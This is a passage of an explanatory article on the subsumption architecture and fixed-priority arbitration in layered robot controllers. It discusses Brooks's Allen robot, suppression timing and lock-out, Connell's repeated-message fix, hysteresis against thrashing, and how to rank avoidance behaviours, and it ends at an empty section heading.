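# Subsumption and layered robot control: fixed priorities among behaviours

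## Why a robot needs a rule for choosing between behaviours

A layered robot controller runs several simple behaviours at the same time. A behaviour is a small control program that turns sensor readings directly into commands for one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles, wandering or heading for a goal. Because all the behaviours share one body, the controller also needs a way to choose which command reaches the motors. The best-known layered design is the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 1986. Priority rules are still in use, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists them among the standard ways to resolve conflicts between the layers of a robot's software.

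### Three purposes and one pair of wheels

A delivery robot in an office corridor has to reach a room at the far end, avoid hitting people, and get to its charger before the battery runs flat. It has one pair of wheels, so it can carry out only one command at a time, which sets the speed of each wheel. This causes no trouble while the corridor is empty and the battery is full. But somebody may step out of a doorway just as the battery drops to 15 per cent, with the charger behind the robot. The goal-seeking behaviour then outputs "forward", the recharging behaviour outputs "turn round", and the avoidance behaviour outputs "stop".

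Averaging the commands of several behaviours can steer a robot into an obstacle. If one behaviour steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average points straight at the pillar. *Physical AI* warns more generally that summed commands can produce an action neither layer was meant to produce. Command fusion tries to combine the preferences of several behaviours into one command more carefully than averaging does. Arbitration is any rule that determines which behaviour's command reaches the motors.

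In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) listed requirements for a robot's controller, starting with the ability to handle conflicting goals. He added that a goal's importance depends on the situation. In his example, a robot is inspecting railway track when a train approaches. Getting off the track then matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance while it gets off. The controller therefore has to give the urgent goal priority without switching off everything else.

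### Sense, plan, act

Before 1986, most designers avoided conflicting commands to the wheels by letting a single plan control them. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes this sense-plan-act design as the dominant view in artificial intelligence at the time. A sensing system turns raw camera or sonar data into a world model, a stored description of where things are. A planner uses the model and a goal to work out a sequence of actions, which an execution system then carries out. Information flows one way, from sensors to motors. The planner handles conflicts between goals, and can route the delivery robot past the charger on its way to the room. This is an advantage over a simple ranking, which cannot weigh a short detour against a flat battery.

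The classic example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) calls the world model the heart of the robot's software. The model held statements in formal logic about the robot's coordinates, which room a box was in, and whether a door was open. To make the sensing good enough, the team simplified the robot's surroundings. They used plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and lit the rooms to nearly eliminate shadows. Even there, Shakey was slow. In the retrospective *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Edward Feigenbaum guessed that the robot probably never covered a kilometre in its working life.

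Hans Moravec's cart at Stanford faced messier surroundings. It moved in lurches, and between lurches a mainframe computer spent 10 to 15 minutes processing its pictures. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) gives its speed as 3 to 5 metres an hour. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) reports that a 20-metre course took about five hours. Two long indoor runs went almost perfectly, though a weakening battery and a busy computer cut one short. On an outdoor run, however, the program kept underestimating how far the cart had moved, so the same obstacles appeared twice in its model, in different places, and blocked a path that was clear. Moravec restarted the program to clear the model, but the program then missed a cardboard icosahedron four metres ahead, and the cart drove into it. Shadows had also shifted by up to half a metre between lurches,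 and the program tended to choose their sharp edges as landmarks.

These problems count less against the design itself than they might seem to. Moravec traced the position errors to something close to an ordinary bug, a step that did not use the program's prediction of where the cart should be. When he corrected that step and ran the outdoor pictures through the program again, almost all the errors disappeared. Faster computers would also have shortened the wait.

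Gat's complaint is more general and harder to fix with a better computer. The world may change during planning, making the plan out of date, or one step may turn out differently from what the planner expected, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat reports that this is called "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot to press the emergency stop. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 840 metres during ten minutes of planning. If planning takes two seconds, the person still covers nearly three metres, which is enough to matter in a corridor. *Physical AI* gives a two-second planner as an example of one that may be too slow for collision avoidance, and recommends repeated sensing and replanning instead of one long pass.

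The Shakey team had already made a small exception to planning by giving their robot two reflexes, which are behaviours that respond to current sensor readings at once, without plan or memory. Nilsson records that Shakey stopped whenever its push bar lost contact with the object it was pushing, and would not move while one of its touch whiskers was bent against something. Commands from the higher software could override either reflex. So the designers of a sense-plan-act robot had also faced the question of which command should take priority, though only for these two reflexes.

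### Slicing the controller by behaviour

Brooks made choosing between behaviours a central question. A sense-plan-act robot needs some version of every stage before it can run, and changing one stage can force changes to the stages next to it. Brooks instead divided the controller by what an observer would see the robot do. Each part connects sensors to motors and achieves something on its own, even if it is something simple.

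To guide the work he listed levels of competence. A level of competence is what the robot can do once a given part of the controller and all the earlier parts are running:

- Level 0: avoid touching objects, whether or not they move.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by picking out distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: map the surroundings and plan routes between places.
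- Level 4: notice changes in surroundings that normally stay the same.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in some desired way.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to fit.

Each level includes the ones before it, so a robot that wanders but bumps into chairs has not reached level 1. When the paper appeared, Brooks had working controllers for levels 0 and 1 and a partial one for level 2, and more than half the levels on the list were still only goals.

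The upper levels contain maps, plans and reasoning, although some people know subsumption as a rejection of all three. Gat points out that the 1986 paper presents the design as a compatible extension of sense-plan-act, and that the radical part is in the examples, where small state machines joined by wires control the robot without a plan. Brooks rejects stored models more plainly in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), with the slogan "the world is its own best model". He argues that the world is always up to date and complete, so a robot that senses it appropriately and often enough has little need of a stored copy. Gat replies that sensors miss things. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so a robot that has just detected the wall should remember it.

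A layer is a group of behaviours that the designer adds to a controller that already works. Brooks's procedure was to build the layer for level 0, debug it thoroughly and never alter it again, then add the layer for level 1 on top, and so on, so a higher layer is one that was added later.

A new layer leaves the old ones unchanged, so it needs a way to intervene in them. Brooks provided two, and both act on the wires that carry signals between the small programs. In suppression, one behaviour's signal blocks another's and replaces it on the wire. In inhibition, the signal blocks the other without replacing it. If the recharging behaviour suppresses the delivery robot's goal-seeking heading, the wheels receive a heading towards the charger, whereas if it inhibits that heading, they receive none. Either effect lasts for a fixed period, called the time constant, after the signal that caused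 it, and then the original signal gets through again.

### The fixed-priority rule

The simplest form of arbitration ignores the wiring and keeps only the order. Let s stand for the situation as the robot's sensors and stored values present it at this moment. The designer ranks the behaviours from 1 to n, with 1 as the highest priority. Behaviour i has an applicability condition c_i(s), a test that comes out true or false and decides whether the behaviour competes for control now, and an action f_i(s), the motor command it would give. Then:

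> The robot does f_k(s), where k is the smallest i for which c_i(s) is true.

This is fixed-priority arbitration. The designer sets the order in advance, and the highest-ranked applicable behaviour takes full control. A programmer will recognise an if / else-if list. For the delivery robot it has three lines:

```
if a person is within 0.5 m:         stop
else if the battery is below 20%:    drive to the charger
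else:                                drive to the goal
```

With a person at 0.4 metres and the battery at 15 per cent, c_1 and c_2 are both true, and the robot stops because 1 is the smaller index. When the person walks on, c_1 becomes false and the robot sets off for the charger. The last line has no test because its condition is always true. Without it, no behaviour would apply in some situations, and the robot would receive no command.

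Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, define a rule for choosing between two behaviours. The robot does S_1(x) if S_1 needs to execute, and otherwise does S_2(x). Replacing S_2 with another such pair gives a list of three, and repeating the step gives a list of any length. In their example, a robot stops if it overheats, recharges if it needs to, and otherwise does its other tasks. Across the eight combinations of the three conditions, the robot stops in the four where it is overheating, recharges in two, does other tasks in one, and does nothing in the eighth.

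The robot has to keep checking the list. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, describes programs of this form, in which an action continues only while its condition is the first true one on the list. He wrote them as conditional statements in LISP and ran the whole list again after every small increment of movement. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) reduces such programs to a list of conditions and actions. The idea is older than subsumption. Kuipers and colleagues show the table that took Shakey through a doorway. The robot goes through if it is in front of an open door, lines up if it is near one, takes a picture if it is near a door whose state is unknown, gives up if the door is closed, and otherwise drives to the door. Shakey's software scanned down to the first true condition, carried out its action, and went back to the top.

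Under this rule, behaviour k controls the robot exactly when c_k is true and c_1 to c_(k−1) are all false. A programmer can therefore completely rewrite the delivery robot's goal-seeking action, and the robot will still stop for a person, provided the test for a person and the stop command work. But if dirt on a sensor keeps c_1 permanently true, the robot stays stopped, however good the other two behaviours are.

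The rule describes a conflict on a single wire well, but it only roughly describes Brooks's robots as a whole. It gives one behaviour control of the whole robot, whereas a subsumption network resolves conflicts separately on each wire, so one layer can set the heading while another controls whether the robot halts.

### A higher layer need not have a higher priority

Priority means which behaviour wins when two compete for the same motor. The height of a layer records when the designer added it. People often treat the two as one thing, and the delivery robot shows why they should not. Suppose its builder began with stopping for people, then added goal-seeking, and added recharging last, after finding the robot dead in a corridor one morning:

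| Behaviour | Layer (order of building) | Priority (1 wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for people | 0, the lowest | 1 |
| Drive to the goal | 1 | 3 |
| Drive to the charger | 2, the highest | 2 |

Higher layers do not always override lower ones, although some descriptions of layered control suggest that they do. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a paper on small evolved robots, describes layered architectures as fixed priorities "in which higher layers suppress lower ones". This is true of the headings in Brooks's first robot, Allen, where the wandering layer's heading replaced the one from the obstacle-avoidance layer beneath it. But Brooks notes that Allen's halt reflex, part of the lowest layer, kept working unchanged under the later layers, so it could stop a movement that a higher layer had ordered. Colledanchise and Ögren put the safety stop at the top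 in their overheating example, while Brooks put collision avoidance at the bottom. A reader who assumes that the higher level always wins in both diagrams will therefore misread the safety behaviour in Brooks's.

### What the order has to cope with

A robot with a fixed order of priorities can still respond to circumstances. The railway robot can permanently rank "leave the track" above "inspect the track" because the condition for leaving is false until a train comes. But the designer then has to write everything that depends on the situation into the conditions in advance. The three-line list treats a battery at 19 per cent the same as one at 2 per cent, even if the goal is a metre away and the charger is at the other end of the building. Brooks argued that layering would make robots robust to failed sensors, sudden changes and new additions. *Physical AI* warns that purely reactive control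 can go round in circles, get trapped or sacrifice a long-term goal. Both can be true of the same machine, so the practical question for any such controller is which faults, surprises and additions its order of priority can withstand.

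## Wiring the first layers of a robot

Brooks's first robot, Allen, was a cylinder about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall. It had three wheels that steered together, a ring of twelve sonars and two cameras, and it could turn almost on the spot. A small onboard processor read the sonars and passed commands to the motors. Most of the computing ran on a Lisp machine (a computer built to run the programming language Lisp) that exchanged messages with the robot by radio.

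The journal paper *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes the controller and what the real robot did with it. MIT issued an earlier version as a memo in September 1985. The memo contains the complete wiring and module code, including many thresholds and delays that the journal version leaves out. Brooks had tried that code only in simulation, and he changed several parts before the journal version appeared.

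### Small state machines

Brooks built each layer from modules. Each module is a finite state machine, so it is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. It also has its own variables. In some states a module sends a message or changes a variable. In others it tests a condition to choose the next state, or waits for certain messages to arrive or a delay to run out.

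The module called Avoid, which steers a moving robot around obstacles, has four states:

```
nil:     wait until a new force and a new heading have both arrived; then plan
plan:    add the two together and store the sum; then go
go:      if the sum is large enough, start; otherwise back to nil
start:   send the motor command that matches the sum; then back to nil
```

Eight states were enough for every module Brooks had written. The modules call Lisp functions to do the geometry, such as adding a force to a heading. Brooks wanted a builder to be able to add a tiny processor for each new module. The state machines are small enough for that, but the Lisp functions need more computing power, and Brooks acknowledged in the 1985 memo that this weakens one of the design's advantages. He estimated that a ring of about 60 one-bit processors could do the geometry for one module.

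Wires carry messages from the outputs of one module to the inputs of others. Each input has a buffer that holds one message, and a new message overwrites the old one even if the module has not read it. The receiver sends no acknowledgement, and the modules run asynchronously. They share no memory, so a module can use another module's result only if a wire connects the two.

Brooks reports that messages get lost quite often. Losing sensor data does little harm, because a map of nearby obstacles loses its value once a newer one exists and should be overwritten. Losing a command matters more if the sender issues it only once.

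### Level 0: keeping clear of things

The first layer has six modules. One of them, Sonar, discards invalid readings and uses the rest to map the distance and direction of each obstacle around the robot. In the 1985 code, it produces a new map every second. It sends the map to two other modules, Feelforce and Collide.

Feelforce treats every detected point as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Let d_i be the distance to point i, and let u_i be an arrow of length 1 from the robot towards it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the total force is:

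> F = −(u_1/d_1² + u_2/d_2² + … + u_n/d_n²)

An obstacle's push is inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so halving the distance makes the push four times as strong. The 1985 version used the fifth power instead, so halving the distance multiplied the push by 32. Brooks wanted distant objects to have almost no effect and very close ones to dominate.

If the force exceeds a threshold, Runaway sends a command to turn and drive in the direction of the force. Collide checks only for objects straight ahead and sends a halt signal when it finds one. It does so whether or not the robot is moving, but the signal has no effect on a stationary robot.

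Two modules, Turn and Forward, control the motors. Turn receives a command with an angle and a distance. It rotates the robot through the angle, then passes the command to Forward, which drives the robot the given distance unless a halt signal arrives on the way. Turn ignores new commands until the movement ends. When the robot has stopped, Forward sends out the wheel readings, which resets Turn so it can accept another command.

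Under level 0 alone, the real robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. This works because, under the force formula, one person can only push the robot directly away, but the pushes from two people add up to a direction they can choose by where they stand.

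Brooks's 1986 paper reports no collisions with fixed or moving obstacles over several hours of running. He adds the serious qualification that the moving obstacles "have, however, been careful to move slowly". If the real robot kept the one-second interval between maps, a person at walking pace could come 1.4 metres closer before the next map showed the change. Brooks accepts that the layer might fail with a fast object or in a very cluttered room.

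Combining fleeing with halting made the robot tolerant of poor measurements. Brooks writes that it worked with very coarsely calibrated sonars and a wide range of force formulas. If Runaway chooses a bad direction, Collide can still stop the robot before it reaches the next obstacle.

### Level 1: wandering

The second layer adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats that heading as a pull, adds the push from Feelforce, and sends Turn a command to move along the sum. The robot then roughly follows Wander's heading but curves away from obstacles. Avoid ignores any sum that would move the robot for less than a second.

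Avoid's command goes onto the wire from Runaway to Turn, where it suppresses Runaway's command. This is reasonable because Avoid's sum already includes the push that Runaway uses. The only other change to the first layer is an extra branch on the wire from Feelforce, which sends the force to Avoid too. In the 1985 source file, each module and wire is labelled with its level, which let Brooks load level 0 alone or with later levels.

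With both layers running, the robot stood still for a few seconds in an open space and then set off in a random direction. Because Brooks had not calibrated the sonars or the force formula, the robot often went slightly too far and came close enough to an obstacle for Runaway to react. The older layer thus corrected errors in the newer one's movements.

### Level 2: heading for a distant place

The third layer sends the robot to places it has picked out from a distance. Brooks planned to find these places with a pair of cameras, but the vision program was unfinished, so a simpler program used the sonars to look for corridors of free space.

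A module called Status reports whether the robot is busy and, after each movement, how far the wheels have taken it. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook starts a search for a corridor. This module also inhibits Wander's heading, so the robot stays still during the search, and resets the two modules that track progress towards a goal. A filter called Look rejects poor corridors and passes a good one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance.

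Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid, where they suppress the random ones from Wander. The robot may not follow them, because Avoid can steer it around an obstacle. Integrate therefore adds up the wheels' actual movements, and Pathplan uses the total to work out the angle and distance still to go. Pathplan stops when the robot is close enough to the goal. A slipping wheel makes the total wrong, and nothing in this layer corrects for that.

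Brooks first tested the layer in simulation, with random errors of up to 5 per cent in each turn and each forward movement. He supplied the corridors by hand. The simulated robot went round a square obstacle on its route, ended up near its goals but not exactly on them, and went back to wandering.

On the real robot, the corridor finder usually chose the most distant point in the room. The robot took a detour when people walked in front of it but still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. If a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, the robot could stop at the wall until Whenlook started a new search. These runs show that the layers could work together, but Brooks does not count the trips or the failures, so we can't tell how often they did.

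The main wires of the finished controller are:

```
LEVEL 0
Sonar      -- map -->        Feelforce, Collide
Feelforce  -- force -->      Runaway
Runaway    -- command -->    Turn
Turn       -- heading -->    Forward
Collide    -- halt -->       Forward

LEVEL 1
Feelforce  -- force -->      Avoid
Wander     -- heading -->    Avoid
Avoid      -- command -->    Turn       (suppresses Runaway's command)

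LEVEL 2
Status     -- busy -->       Whenlook
Status     -- movement -->   Integrate
Integrate  -- total -->      Pathplan
Look       -- corridor -->   Pathplan
Pathplan   -- heading -->    Avoid      (suppresses Wander's heading)
Whenlook   -- signal -->     Wander     (inhibits Wander's heading)
Whenlook   -- reset -->      Pathplan, Integrate
```

### A person steps in front of the robot

The following episode is an illustration with mostly invented numbers. The one-second map and the thresholds for Avoid (1) and Runaway (3) come from the 1985 code, and the 20-second suppression of Runaway's command comes from an example in the 1986 paper.

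The robot is on an open floor with a goal 6 metres straight ahead. The goal pulls with a constant force of 4, and a person at distance d pushes with a force of 1/d². The robot drives at 0.3 metres a second and turns at 100 degrees a second. Each unit of force produces one second of driving, or 0.3 metres. Collide sends a halt if anything in the robot's path is closer than 0.6 metres. All angles are relative to the robot's current heading.

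| Time (s) | Map from Sonar | Force from Feelforce | Heading from Pathplan | Command from Avoid | Command from Runaway | Signal from Collide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | clear | 0 | 0°, 6.0 m | 0°, 1.2 m | – | – |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | clear | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 3.0 | person at 0.5 m, 20° left | 4.0, towards 160° right | – | – | 160° right, 1.2 m (blocked) | halt |
| 3.2 | – | – | 0°, 5.1 m | 80° right, 0.4 m | – | – |
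| 4.0 | person at 0.5 m, 100° left | 4.0, towards 80° right | – | – | 80° right, 1.2 m (blocked) | – |
| 5.0 | person at 0.63 m, 128° left | 2.5, towards 52° right | – | – | – | – |
| 5.4 | – | – | 85° left, 5.0 m | 45° left, 0.8 m | – | – |

The person steps into the robot's path at 2.4 seconds and stands still. No wire signals this until the next map at 3.0 seconds, and by then the robot has driven another 18 centimetres.

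The new map triggers Collide and Feelforce at the same time. Collide sends its halt signal straight to Forward, which stops the robot. Feelforce reports a push of 4.0, which is above Runaway's threshold, so Runaway sends a command to flee. That command does not reach Turn, because Avoid's command at 0.0 seconds is still suppressing it. Turn would have ignored it anyway, since the earlier movement has not ended.

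By 3.2 seconds the robot has driven 0.9 metres and is standing still. Forward's message resets Turn, and the wheel readings pass through Status and Integrate to Pathplan, which sends a heading for the remaining 5.1 metres. Avoid still has the latest force in its buffer. The goal pulls forwards with a force of 4.0 and the person pushes backwards with about 3.8, leaving 0.2 forwards. The person also pushes to the right with about 1.4, so the sum points 80 degrees to the right and is just strong enough to pass Avoid's threshold.

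The robot turns and drives 0.4 metres to the side. Runaway sends another command at 4.0 seconds, with the same result. At 5.4 seconds Pathplan sends a corrected heading for the goal. The repulsive force from the person is now weaker, so Avoid's sum points mostly forwards, and the robot passes about 0.7 metres from the person.

Pathplan receives only the total distance and direction that the wheels have travelled, which it uses to correct the course after each detour. It gets no information about the person, so a builder could replace Avoid with a better way of steering around people without changing Pathplan, provided the robot still reported its movements accurately.

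### When a suppression lasts too long

Runaway's commands do not matter in this episode because Avoid also takes the person into account. The long suppression becomes a problem once Avoid has finished, because it continues until the time constant runs out. Any command Runaway sends before then is lost, since the wire does not store it.

Suppose that Avoid sends its last command at 0 seconds, the robot stops after 3 seconds, and a person walks up to it at 6 seconds. Runaway now sends a command every second:

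```
seconds          0         5         10        15        20        25
Avoid sends      A
Runaway's wire   ########################################----------
person close                 ======================================
Runaway sends                x x x x x x x x x x x x x x R
robot            >>>>>>..................................>>>>>>>>>>

#  blocked     -  open     x  command lost     R  command gets through
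>  moving      .  standing still
```

The robot stands beside the person for 14 seconds, although Runaway is working correctly and no other behaviour needs the motors. Collide cannot help either, since it can only stop a robot that is driving forwards.

The drawing leaves out Wander, whose next heading would also make Avoid move the robot away. But a goal-seeking robot may have to wait for that heading too, because in the 1985 code each heading from Pathplan blocks Wander's for 15 seconds. If Pathplan sent its last heading at 0 seconds, the robot would start to move between 15 and 20 seconds, depending on when Wander's next heading was due.

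If the time constant is too short, a behaviour can lose the wire between its messages. In the 1985 code, Avoid suppresses Runaway for only 1.5 seconds at a time. Wander sends a heading about every ten seconds, so Avoid holds the wire for about 1.5 seconds out of ten. This may be enough for a behaviour that needs the motors only briefly, but not for one that has to keep control for longer.

The two published values for nearly the same connection therefore differ by a factor of 13, and neither suits every situation. The 20-second value is also hard to reconcile with the reported runs. If Avoid sent a command every ten seconds, it would renew the block before the block ended, and Runaway would never act. But Brooks saw Runaway react on the real robot at level 1, so either that robot used a shorter value or Avoid often sent nothing. O'Reilly (2005) notes in the MIT lecture *Control Arbitration*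 that builders tune these constants by experiment. The right value depends on how long a task takes, which can change from one run to the next.

In Brooks's 1985 memo, a module called Grabber stopped the robot before it set off for a new goal and blocked commands from Runaway and Wander for two seconds so that the sonar readings could settle. Brooks noted that the robot could not avoid objects that approached it during that time. The 1986 controller has no Grabber. It waits until the robot is idle before looking for a corridor, and then inhibits only the wandering.

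### Connell's repair

Jonathan Connell, who built a can-collecting robot called Herbert at MIT in the late 1980s, developed a better arrangement. A behaviour repeats its command for as long as it needs control, instead of sending one command that holds a wire for a long time. Each message blocks the competing signal only briefly.

Brooks adopted this approach in a later programming language for his robots. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990) gives the usual interval between evaluations as 0.04 seconds, which allows 25 messages a second. Each suppression or inhibition lasted two intervals, or 0.08 seconds, so the next message arrived before the previous block ended, and a small irregularity in timing did not let the competing command through.

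With this change, the same encounter looks like this:

```
seconds          0         5         10        15        20        25
Avoid sends      AAAAAA
Runaway's wire   ######--------------------------------------------
person close                 ======================================
Runaway sends                RRRRRR
robot            >>>>>>......>>>>>>

#  blocked     -  open     A, R  repeated commands that get through
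```

The Avoid behaviour stops sending messages when the robot stops, and its block ends less than a tenth of a second later. Runaway can then move the robot as soon as the person comes close. The designer no longer has to guess how long a task will take, because the messages continue for exactly as long as the task does.

The wires now follow the fixed-priority rule much more closely, with a delay of at most 0.08 seconds. In the 1986 arrangement, a behaviour could still control the wire because its condition had been true 20 seconds earlier.

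O'Reilly describes another way to get the same result. Each behaviour sets a flag while it needs control, and a central program passes on the command of the highest-ranked behaviour whose flag is set. Behaviours then don't have to send the same command 25 times a second, but the method needs a central program that can read every flag, and Brooks's network does not.

A stream works well for a condition that persists, such as a person standing in the way, but less well for a momentary event, such as a bumper touching a table leg. If the robot's command to reverse depends directly on the bumper, the command ends as soon as the robot starts to back away and contact is lost. The robot then drives into the table leg again.

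Connell dealt with such events by giving the behaviour one bit of memory that resets itself. In electronics, such a device is called a retriggerable monostable. The event sets the bit to true and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the bit becomes false again. If t_last is the time of the latest event and T is the length of the timer, then at time t:

> the bit is true if t − t_last < T, and false otherwise.

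With T set to 1 second, a bump makes the robot reverse for one second. A second bump after 0.6 seconds restarts the timer, so the robot reverses for 1.6 seconds in total. O'Reilly notes that the behaviour can also clear the bit after using it, and compares the timer to a watchdog that discards outdated information.

This brings back a preset time, but it does less harm than the old time constant, which belonged to a wire and applied to every command that arrived on it. The new timer records one recent event for one behaviour, so the designer can set its length according to how long that event stays relevant. It can still cause a lock-out if T is too long and nothing clears the bit. For example, a robot that reverses for 20 seconds after every bump will block its lower-ranked behaviours for that long.

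### Switching back and forth near a threshold

If control can pass from one behaviour to another within a tenth of a second, a robot may switch too often. Suppose the delivery robot's battery is close to the 20 per cent threshold for recharging, with the charger behind the robot and the goal in front. Many robots estimate charge from the battery's voltage, which drops slightly when the motors work hard and recovers when they stop. The reading can therefore cross the threshold several times a second.

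| Battery reading | One threshold at 20% | On below 20%, off above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2% | goal | goal |
| 19.9% | charger | charger |
| 20.1% | goal | charger |
| 19.8% | charger | charger |
| 20.2% | goal | charger |

With one threshold, the robot changes direction four times in five readings. It may use up its remaining charge turning round in the middle of the corridor. O'Reilly lists this fault, called thrashing, among the things to look for when debugging a controller. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks requires the choice between behaviours to avoid thrashing, and also to respond to the present situation and still achieve the robot's long-term goals. The long suppressions of 1986 had limited thrashing as a side effect, because a behaviour that took control of a wire kept it for some time. Connell's short messages removed both the lock-out and this protection.

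The cure is to use separate thresholds for turning a behaviour on and off. Engineers call this hysteresis:

```
if the battery is below 20%:    needs_charge = true
if the battery is above 90%:    needs_charge = false
otherwise:                      leave needs_charge as it was
```

The applicability condition for recharging is now the stored value needs_charge, which depends partly on what the robot was doing before. The order of the behaviours and the rule for choosing the winner stay the same.

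The gap between the two thresholds has to be wider than the ordinary variation in the reading and has to allow for changes that the behaviour itself causes. If a robot backs away from anything closer than 0.5 metres and stops at 0.51 metres, its goal-seeking behaviour will bring it forward again, and the two behaviours will alternate indefinitely. If it backs away to 0.8 metres instead, a person in the way has time to move on, or the goal-seeking behaviour has room to steer around them.

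A wide gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds can keep a robot still for longer than necessary. A robot that stops for a person at 0.5 metres and waits until they are 0.8 metres away will stay stopped for somebody at 0.7 metres who is no longer in its path. The wider gap does not delay the stop, because the stopping threshold is still 0.5 metres. For a safety behaviour, the designer can therefore choose the stopping threshold for safety and widen the gap by raising only the restarting threshold.

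In Brooks's later language, each behaviour has an activation level, a number that the controller recalculates about 25 times a second. The behaviour becomes active when this number reaches a threshold, then stays active for a further period, 2 seconds unless the programmer chooses another value. Each new crossing of the threshold restarts the period, so a reading that fluctuates several times a second cannot turn the behaviour off.

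A time limit and a pair of thresholds fail in different circumstances. If the battery reading stays above 20 per cent for five seconds and then below it for five, a two-second limit will let the robot switch each time, but thresholds of 20 and 90 per cent will not. If one false sonar echo makes an obstacle appear 0.4 metres away, the robot will stop under either method. With the thresholds, it can move again at the next correct reading, but with the time limit it stays stopped for two more seconds. Lower-ranked behaviours remain blocked during that time even though the reason for stopping has passed, so making the limit much longer will recreate the lock-out.

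Brooks also used a slower form of memory on Attila, a six-legged robot with 23 actuators and 150 sensors. Sensor events raised quantities with names such as "drowsiness" and "panic", which ranged from 0 to 15 and influenced which behaviours were active. By default, each quantity fell by one unit every 12 seconds, so a quantity at 15 took three minutes to reach zero. Brooks writes that this made the robot slightly less responsive to rapid changes around it. When he described Attila, it had behaviours only for walking and basic survival, so it had not yet shown that the method could keep a robot on a longer task.

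A builder can find both timing faults by recording which behaviour controls the motors. O'Reilly recommends displaying the active behaviour, the sensor values and the state of the arbitration, or playing a different tone for each behaviour so that the builder can watch the robot instead of a screen. Thrashing then sounds like two tones alternating rapidly. In a lock-out, one behaviour keeps sending commands but none has control, so the builder also has to record the commands that never reach the motors.

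## Deciding which behaviour outranks which

Short, repeated messages keep a robot's wiring close to a fixed order of priority, but the designer still has to choose that order. Brooks's design seems to get the most important choice wrong. Collision avoidance is the lowest layer and higher layers suppress lower ones, so the wandering layer could presumably override the behaviour that keeps the robot off the walls.

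Teaching texts disagree about which way the priority runs. Brooks meant higher layers to take precedence, and the abstract of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes them subsuming the roles of lower layers by suppressing their outputs. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) reverse this order in lecture slides on a simulated robot that gathers rock samples on Mars, stating that obstacle avoidance is the lowest-level behaviour and hence has the highest priority. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence for Robotics* even derives the word "subsumption" from lower layers taking precedence over higher ones.

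*Subsumption Architecture*, a set of course notes that Alan Creak wrote at the University of Auckland in 1997, follows Brooks in letting higher-numbered behaviours suppress lower ones. Creak's invented example is a robot that clears rubbish from the floor, with behaviours numbered from 0 to 8. Behaviour 2 reverses the robot when a touch sensor high on its front meets something, and behaviour 4 drives it towards a small object on the floor. Creak asks what happens if the touch sensor comes on while the robot is approaching an object, and leaves the answer as a refinement. As numbered, behaviour 4 suppresses behaviour 2, so a robot that has spotted a sweet wrapper under a table keeps pushing against the table. Swapping the two ranks stops the pushing, but the robot then backs away, sees the wrapper again and returns.

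Designers have found several ways to make avoidance win.

### Building avoidance into the higher layer

When Allen's higher-layer Avoid module suppresses the lower-layer Runaway module, Avoid's commands replace Runaway's but still steer the robot around obstacles.

Whether the new command is as safe as the old one depends on the numbers. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, the goal pulls the robot forwards with force P, and the obstacle pushes it back with force F. With the 1985 thresholds of 3 for Runaway and 1 for Avoid, Avoid drives the robot forwards while Runaway would have fled if both of these hold:

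> F > 3 and P − F > 1

Both conditions can hold only if P is greater than 4. With a pull of exactly 4, Avoid stops sending commands just as Runaway starts to react, and Runaway can use the wire once Avoid's last suppression ends. If the designer raises the pull to 6 to make the robot head for its goal more strongly, the two conditions overlap for any F between 3 and 5. With a push of 1/d², this happens between 58 and 45 centimetres from the obstacle. In that range, Avoid sends the robot towards the obstacle and blocks Runaway's command to move away. The change to the goal-seeking layer has weakened avoidance without any change to the avoidance layer.

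Under this arrangement, obstacle avoidance also depends on how each later layer that drives the motors is wired. The goal-seeking module, Pathplan, sends its headings through Avoid, but the rules of subsumption would also have let a builder wire it straight to Turn. The robot would then head for its goal with nothing to steer it around a chair.

### Keeping the stop signal on its own wire

Allen would still not have hit the chair immediately, because neither of the later layers Brooks describes suppresses or inhibits the wire carrying Collide's halt signal. The robot therefore stops for an obstacle straight ahead, no matter which layer ordered the movement or how bad the order was.

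The halt signal stops the current movement but does not prevent the next one. If the next command also points at the obstacle, the robot sets off and continues until the next sonar map triggers another halt. With one map a second and a speed of 0.3 metres a second, the robot can travel 30 centimetres before that happens, so it could reach a chair 60 centimetres away in two such movements. Allen is protected because Avoid normally chooses a better direction for the next movement. For the stop to hold without relying on Avoid, the signal must continue for as long as the obstacle is there and prevent the motors from starting.

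Collide does not stop turns either. This hardly matters on Allen, whose round body sweeps over very little new floor as it turns. On a long rectangular robot, a turn would swing the rear corners into anything beside them, so the wiring would need a second halt line.

The architecture does not reserve the halt wire for the halt signal, so a later layer may tap it like any other wire. Allen's halt is safe from the higher layers only because Brooks chose not to have them tap that wire. Gat observes more generally that layered construction is the recommended method in subsumption, but the architecture has no mechanism that enforces or even supports it.

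### Ranking avoidance first

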